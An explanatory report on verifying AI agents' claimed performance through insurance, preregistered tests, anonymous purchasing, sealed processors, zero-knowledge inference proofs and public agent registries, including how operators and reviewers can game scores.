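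Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25 million in coverage for problems such as underperformance and false answers. It too is an intermediary, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. Munich Re, by contrast, is itself a large insurer. Under its aiSure policies, on sale since 2018, it agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system misses the target. It insures a mortgage-screening tool that it also evaluated, so the company that assessed the tool pays for mistakes.

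A policy like Munich Re's aiSure is the closest existing product to a check on a claim such as "resolves 87% of customer requests". If Munich Re guaranteed 80% and the agent managed 70%, the insurer would have to pay, so it would want to know the real rate before setting a price. It would also have to settle claims with the operator, which counts the customers who stop replying.

### Insurers also want to sell policies

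Insurers profit when more companies use AI. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a Transformer article by writers from AIUC, presents this as an advantage because it gives insurers a reason to make AI both safe and widely used. But an insurer trying to win customers may also relax its requirements or cut its prices, since it collects premiums immediately and may not face claims for years.

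Insurance against hacking gives some evidence of this. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and poorly enforced. Trout replies that insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second login step. Trout works for AIUC, though he finished the underlying research before joining and AIUC didn't fund it.

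Both accounts can be right, since Trout's examples are newer, but they suggest that insurers of AI could take years to become good evaluators. Trout also argues that crude pricing would help, because even premiums based only on a company's size and industry rise as the company does more business, which discourages reckless growth. That may be true, but a buyer couldn't use such premiums to compare agents from two companies of the same size and industry.

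Most insurers are currently moving away from covering AI. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS. Insurers that exclude this damage have no reason to assess AI systems.

### Rare disasters

An insurer can badly misjudge the chance of a rare disaster for a long time without losing money on it. If the true chance is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without a disaster. In that case, an insurer that had put the chance at 0.1% would look right throughout. The Brier score also barely penalizes this error, because reporting 0.1% instead of 1% raises the expected penalty by less than 0.0001 per year.

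Trout's best counterexample is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. He adds that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody can do with a reactor. But he accepts that AI changes fast enough to make estimates from past losses unreliable.

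Insurers may also lack the money to pay claims. Insurance normally works because claims arise independently. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* describes an insurer with no reserves that charges £100 for a policy with a 10% chance of a £600 claim. With ten independent policies, the insurer has a 26% chance of owing more than it has collected. With 100, the chance is about 2%. But if all 100 customers use the same AI model and fail together, there is a 10% chance that the insurer will owe £60,000 after collecting £10,000.

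Developers already face a shortage of insurance. CSIS reports that OpenAI has at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. A limit on cover also gives the insurer less reason to guard against the worst outcomes, because an insurer that pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $50 billion.

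One way to raise more money is to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes one for the leading developers. The mutual would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. With five equal members, a $1 billion accident at one company would cost each member $200 million, so each would have a good reason to watch the others. But the companies being assessed would own the assessor, and if they all thought the risk was small, they could agree on easy standards.

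Outside investors could also bear some of the loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers deposit money and earn regular payments from the developer, but can lose the deposit if a defined disaster happens. CSIS would have the government cover the largest losses. It cites a sketch by AIUC and others in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool covers the next tens of billions. This would compensate victims, but taxpayers would bear the largest losses, and private insurers would have no stake in estimating those losses accurately.

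### Harm that nobody has to pay for

Insurers base their premiums on the claims they expect to pay, which can be much less than the harm. Suppose the customer-service agent wrongly refuses 10,000 people a $30 refund each and none of them sues. The customers lose $300,000, but the operator's liability insurer pays no claims. The insurer also has little reason to care whether the agent resolves 70% or 87% of emails, since an unanswered question rarely leads to a lawsuit.

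The law also leaves larger gaps. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that US developers are generally liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If an operator pays a developer $40,000 a year under such terms and a faulty model causes $1 million in losses, the operator or its insurer may have to cover the other $960,000. That gives the insurer a reason to assess the model, but the insurer may lack the necessary access.

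The usual reply is to change the law. Trout favors making developers liable for certain catastrophes even if nobody proves negligence. He points to workers' compensation, which made US employers responsible for injuries in the 1910s. Insurers then sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although better technology contributed. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

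Wider liability would matter most for disasters. Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can do much less to reduce small risks and accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because customers already punish careless sellers. Insurance can even make a company less careful, since someone else pays for its mistakes. Buyers of customer-service agents are slow to notice failures, so they may punish careless operators less than Trout assumes. Still, a furniture shop would probably gain more from a performance guarantee than from a law requiring liability insurance.

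### Findings that stay private

An insurer needs an accurate assessment for its own use but has no obvious reason to publish it, and may even have a reason to hide it. Trout reports that after some hacking incidents, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written account could help someone prove negligence. This lowered the insurer's expected costs but made it harder for the company to prevent another attack.

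Trout proposes laws requiring disclosure, like those that already make companies report data breaches. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modeled on one where pilots report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Insurers could use the AI database to estimate how often agents fail. But the voluntary reports would be anonymous, so the shop couldn't look up its own operator.

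The shop could learn more from the price of the operator's insurance. If two similar operators buy the same $1 million of cover, one for $20,000 a year and the other for $60,000, the second operator's insurer probably considers its agent riskier. An operator with a low premium has a reason to show it to customers, and a shop can ask the others for theirs. The shop would also need to see the policy's limit and exclusions, because a policy that excludes wrongful refunds could be cheap for any refunds agent.

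## Making a score checkable without trusting the operator

Fees, penalties and insurance can give people a reason to report honestly. If outsiders can also check how the operator or evaluator produced a score, trusting the score depends less on anyone's honesty. They need more than one check, because an operator can choose its tasks after seeing the results, hide bad runs or test a better agent than the one it sells.

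### Plans, hidden tasks, logs and reruns

The easiest check is for the operator to publish a test plan before the test. Reuel and colleagues ask for a public, timestamped plan that includes the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that also fixes the exact model version, the random seeds and the limits on text, time and retries. The operator of the customer-service agent might commit to 500 emails, one try per email and a separate count of customers who stop replying. If the operator later dropped 50 failures, readers could see that it had broken its plan.

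Before publishing the plan, the operator could privately try ten versions of the test and pick the one that suits its agent. It could prevent this suspicion by promising to test on emails that don't exist yet, such as 500 chosen at random from those that arrive next month. Honest evaluators also sometimes have to change a plan, for example when a grading rule turns out to be ambiguous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

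Keeping the tasks secret stops the operator from tuning its agent on them. But if the agent runs on the operator's servers, the evaluator has to send the tasks there, and the operator can read them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026) point out that tasks can leak into later training by accident even if the company has promised not to keep them. They cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. The safest policy is to use each secret task only once, which is expensive. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faulty tasks like those in FrontierMath.

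Full logs of what the agent did let a reader recalculate the score under a different rule, or notice that the agent looked up the answers. However, a complete log of one run doesn't show that it was the only run. An evaluator can prevent unrecorded runs by withholding the tasks until the test and releasing them only once. Some logs can't be made public because they contain customers' private details or dangerous information. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a proposal from Canada's institute that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold material such as data on chemical weapons.

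A second evaluator can rerun the test, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This exposes invented results, but a rerun with the same tasks and grader will repeat the first evaluator's mistakes. New tasks would reveal more, though the two scores might then differ only because one set of tasks was harder. The second evaluator also needs the version of the agent the first one tested. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore want evaluators to keep access to a model after the company has replaced it.

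### Buying the agent anonymously

An operator that knows who its evaluators are can give them a better agent than its customers get. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for an AI provider to save money without customers noticing. The provider can switch to a smaller model, store the model's numbers less precisely, ignore earlier parts of a conversation or cut the time the model spends reasoning.

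An evaluator can subscribe under another name to test the agent that ordinary customers get. Suppose the agent resolves 87% of 200 emails in the official test and 75% of 200 similar emails through the anonymous account. If the two agents were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 such comparisons.

Occasional substitutions are harder to catch. Song cites research on a statistical test that compares a provider's answers with samples from the genuine model. The test doesn't detect the substitution when the provider uses a different model for 20% of requests or fewer.

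The operator might also recognize the evaluator's account, because a shop with no sales that sends 200 emails in an afternoon looks odd. If ten of the operator's real customers each mixed 20 test emails into their normal traffic, the evaluator would have its 200, and the operator would have trouble picking them out. Even then, the result would apply only to the agent the operator was running that week.

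### Fingerprints and sealed processors

Cryptography can tie a score to a particular model and test. The simplest tool is a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An operator can publish the hashes of its model, scaffold and test before a run while keeping the files secret. An auditor who later sees the files can recompute the hashes and confirm that the operator hasn't swapped any of them.

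Publishing a test's fingerprint takes almost no time or money, but it doesn't prove that the operator ran the test or reported the result correctly. The operator could also publish fingerprints for ten tests and reveal only the one with the best score, so it should have to reveal every test for which it publishes a fingerprint.

A sealed processor can vouch for the run itself. It encrypts its working memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read what is inside. It also holds a secret key from the manufacturer, with which it signs a statement of exactly what software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such processors as follows:

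1. The processor starts up and signs a fingerprint of its software. The model's owner and the evaluator both check that this is the software they agreed on.
2. The owner sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's files.
3. The processor runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. It signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a public log.
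5. When a customer later uses the model, a sealed processor checks that the model has the same fingerprint and signs each answer.

The check on customers' answers matters most to a buyer, because it stops the operator from testing one model and selling another.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They had no sealed graphics chips, so they ran it on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an unsealed graphics chip. They also had to compress the model to make it fit, so the signed score was for the compressed version, which got 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model.

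Sealed graphics chips have since removed most of this slowdown. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which sealing reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first time one organization's private commercial model was tested on another's secret benchmark without either seeing the other's material. A 2024 trial had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five test questions. In the new test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a sealed H100 GPU and answered safety prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from the industry group MLCommons. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts.

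The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its service signed and verified the report on what software was running. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the model's code because some of it was proprietary, but it accepted the arrangement. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, but they disclose these weaknesses. They also found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do. They haven't yet tried running a model across many sealed chips, which the largest models would require.

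Agents are harder to test in a sealed environment because the processor has to block outgoing messages to keep the test secret, and a customer-service agent has to send messages to look up orders and issue refunds. The evaluator would have to build a simulated shop inside the environment. Neither Schnabl and colleagues nor Trask and colleagues tested an agent this way.

### Proving a score mathematically

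A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret behind it, and it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test scores. Each proof shows that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question, while keeping the model's parameters secret.

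The software first translates the model into a long list of equations. The owner runs the model on each test question, then computes a proof that the model's secret parameters satisfy all the equations for that question and answer. Someone with a different model would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers, or the owner can combine the proofs into one that reveals only the score. A customer can later demand a proof that an answer came from the same model.

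The method was slow in 2024. The largest language model that South and colleagues handled had 250,000 parameters, and each token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove. A test with 500 one-token answers would have taken 16 days to prove on one machine, although each proof took less than three seconds to check.

Two systems from 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system and compares the two. The table's measurement for zkLLM, an earlier system, comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The hardware and the exact statements proved differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

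| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce proofs | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | South and colleagues |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run of the model | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion of them active for each token | 1 second per 111 tokens | Solberg |

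Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If the customer-service agent made ten such requests per email, proving a test of 500 emails would cost $320. That is affordable for a test, but proving every answer to every customer would be expensive. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

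Customers could instead demand proofs for a few random answers, as South and colleagues suggest. If an operator secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of answers, a random sample of 30 would include at least one answer from the cheaper model about 96% of the time.

Both new systems prove the output of a modified model that calculates only in whole numbers, because ordinary models round slightly differently from one run to the next. In one test, Sable's version agreed with the original model's first choice of next token 86.3% of the time. The proof therefore applies to what customers get only if the operator sells them the whole-number version. Sable also doesn't hide the parameters, so it suits only models that are already public. FlashProve hides them, but by default each proof covers a single token, and the provider can cut a reply short without failing the check.

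Song's design doesn't need the modified model because it checks random samples of the computation that the provider actually ran. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

These proofs can verify what the model computed, but not whether staff quietly corrected its answers. No proof can establish that a customer who stopped writing was satisfied.

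### Public registries and fake customers

Buyers also need somewhere to look up evidence about an agent. ERC-8004 is a standard for public agent registries on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. It defines one registry for identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks, which could include signed results from sealed processors and mathematical proofs. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until May 13. They found no working registry of independent checks on any of them.

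An entry in the identity registry consists mainly of a number and a link to a file containing the owner's description of the agent. Nobody has to verify the file, and the link can be empty. Of the 173,473 registered agents, only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. A listing is therefore no evidence that an agent works or even exists.

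Anyone except an agent's registered owner or authorized operator can rate it, even without having used it. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Owners can also easily evade the ban on rating their own agents by opening a new account, putting a little money in it and rating the agent from there.

A fake rating typically cost between $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. If an agent has four ratings that average 80 out of 100, its owner could raise the average to 90 with four fake ratings of 100, for about one cent on Base. A single rating of 130 would do the same, because the registry doesn't enforce a maximum of 100.

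Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing which accounts got their first money from the same source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. One company can fund many genuine accounts, so shared funding doesn't prove fraud. But without the flagged reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings. Fake ratings can also hurt rivals. Among the agents on BNB Smart Chain that kept some ratings, removing the flagged ones typically raised the score by about 9 points.

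The standard's designers warn that a plain average is easy to manipulate and expect buyers to choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services that would rate the reviewers don't exist yet. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that nothing in the rating system limits how much money software could lose if it uses such a score to decide payments.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified payment or task. This would stop the cheapest fakes, but an operator could still buy from itself through a second account and get nearly all of its money back. They also suggest requiring reviewers to put down a deposit that they lose if a rating is found to be fake. That would cost a dishonest operator more, if someone independent settles disputes.

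### Correct scores from badly chosen tasks

Suppose the operator publishes its plan in advance, runs the customer-service agent in a sealed processor and gets a signed score of 87%. Every step is honest. The agent resolves 95% of simple questions, such as where an order is, and 45% of disputes about damaged goods. The operator's test contains mostly simple questions, but half of the furniture shop's emails are disputes:

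| | Operator's test | Furniture shop, per 500 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 420 | 250 |
| Disputes | 80 | 250 |
| Emails resolved | 435 (87%) | 350 (70%) |

The signature is genuine and the score is correct, but the shop will get 70%. South and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a proved result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The operator could fix this case by publishing the two rates separately, because the shop knows its mix of emails and could then work out the 70% itself.

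An evaluator with no stake in the score could make the same mistake. Independence depends on what the evaluator gains or loses from the result, while *validity* depends on whether the test measures what readers think it measures. The operator's own engineers might run a more valid test than a university group would, because they know how to set up the agent and which emails are typical.

An independent test can also be too small. If the university group tries 50 emails and the agent resolves 40, the result is 80%, but chance alone could produce that result if the true rate were anywhere from about 70% to 90%, so the test can't show whether the operator's 87% is right for this shop. The International Network's guide advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, choose enough tasks, explain how the tasks relate to real use, and compare automated graders with human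 judgments on a sample. It mainly covers tests of models and leaves the special problems of testing agents to other guides.

Limited access can also weaken a good test. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If evaluators can test only the public version of a model, its safety filters may hide what it can do, and request limits may leave them with too few runs. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, the highest of which lets evaluators inspect and retrain the model. They would reserve that level for cases such as a large jump in abilities, because it also makes the company's secrets more likely to leak.

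Limiting an evaluator's access usually makes a product look less capable. If the evaluator of the customer-service agent can't connect it to a database of orders, the agent will fail at refunds it could otherwise handle, so the operator has a good reason to help. A developer facing a test for dangerous abilities has a reason to limit access, because an evaluator who finds few abilities will report that the model seems safe. An evaluator who finds no danger should therefore state how long they had to test the model and what they could access.
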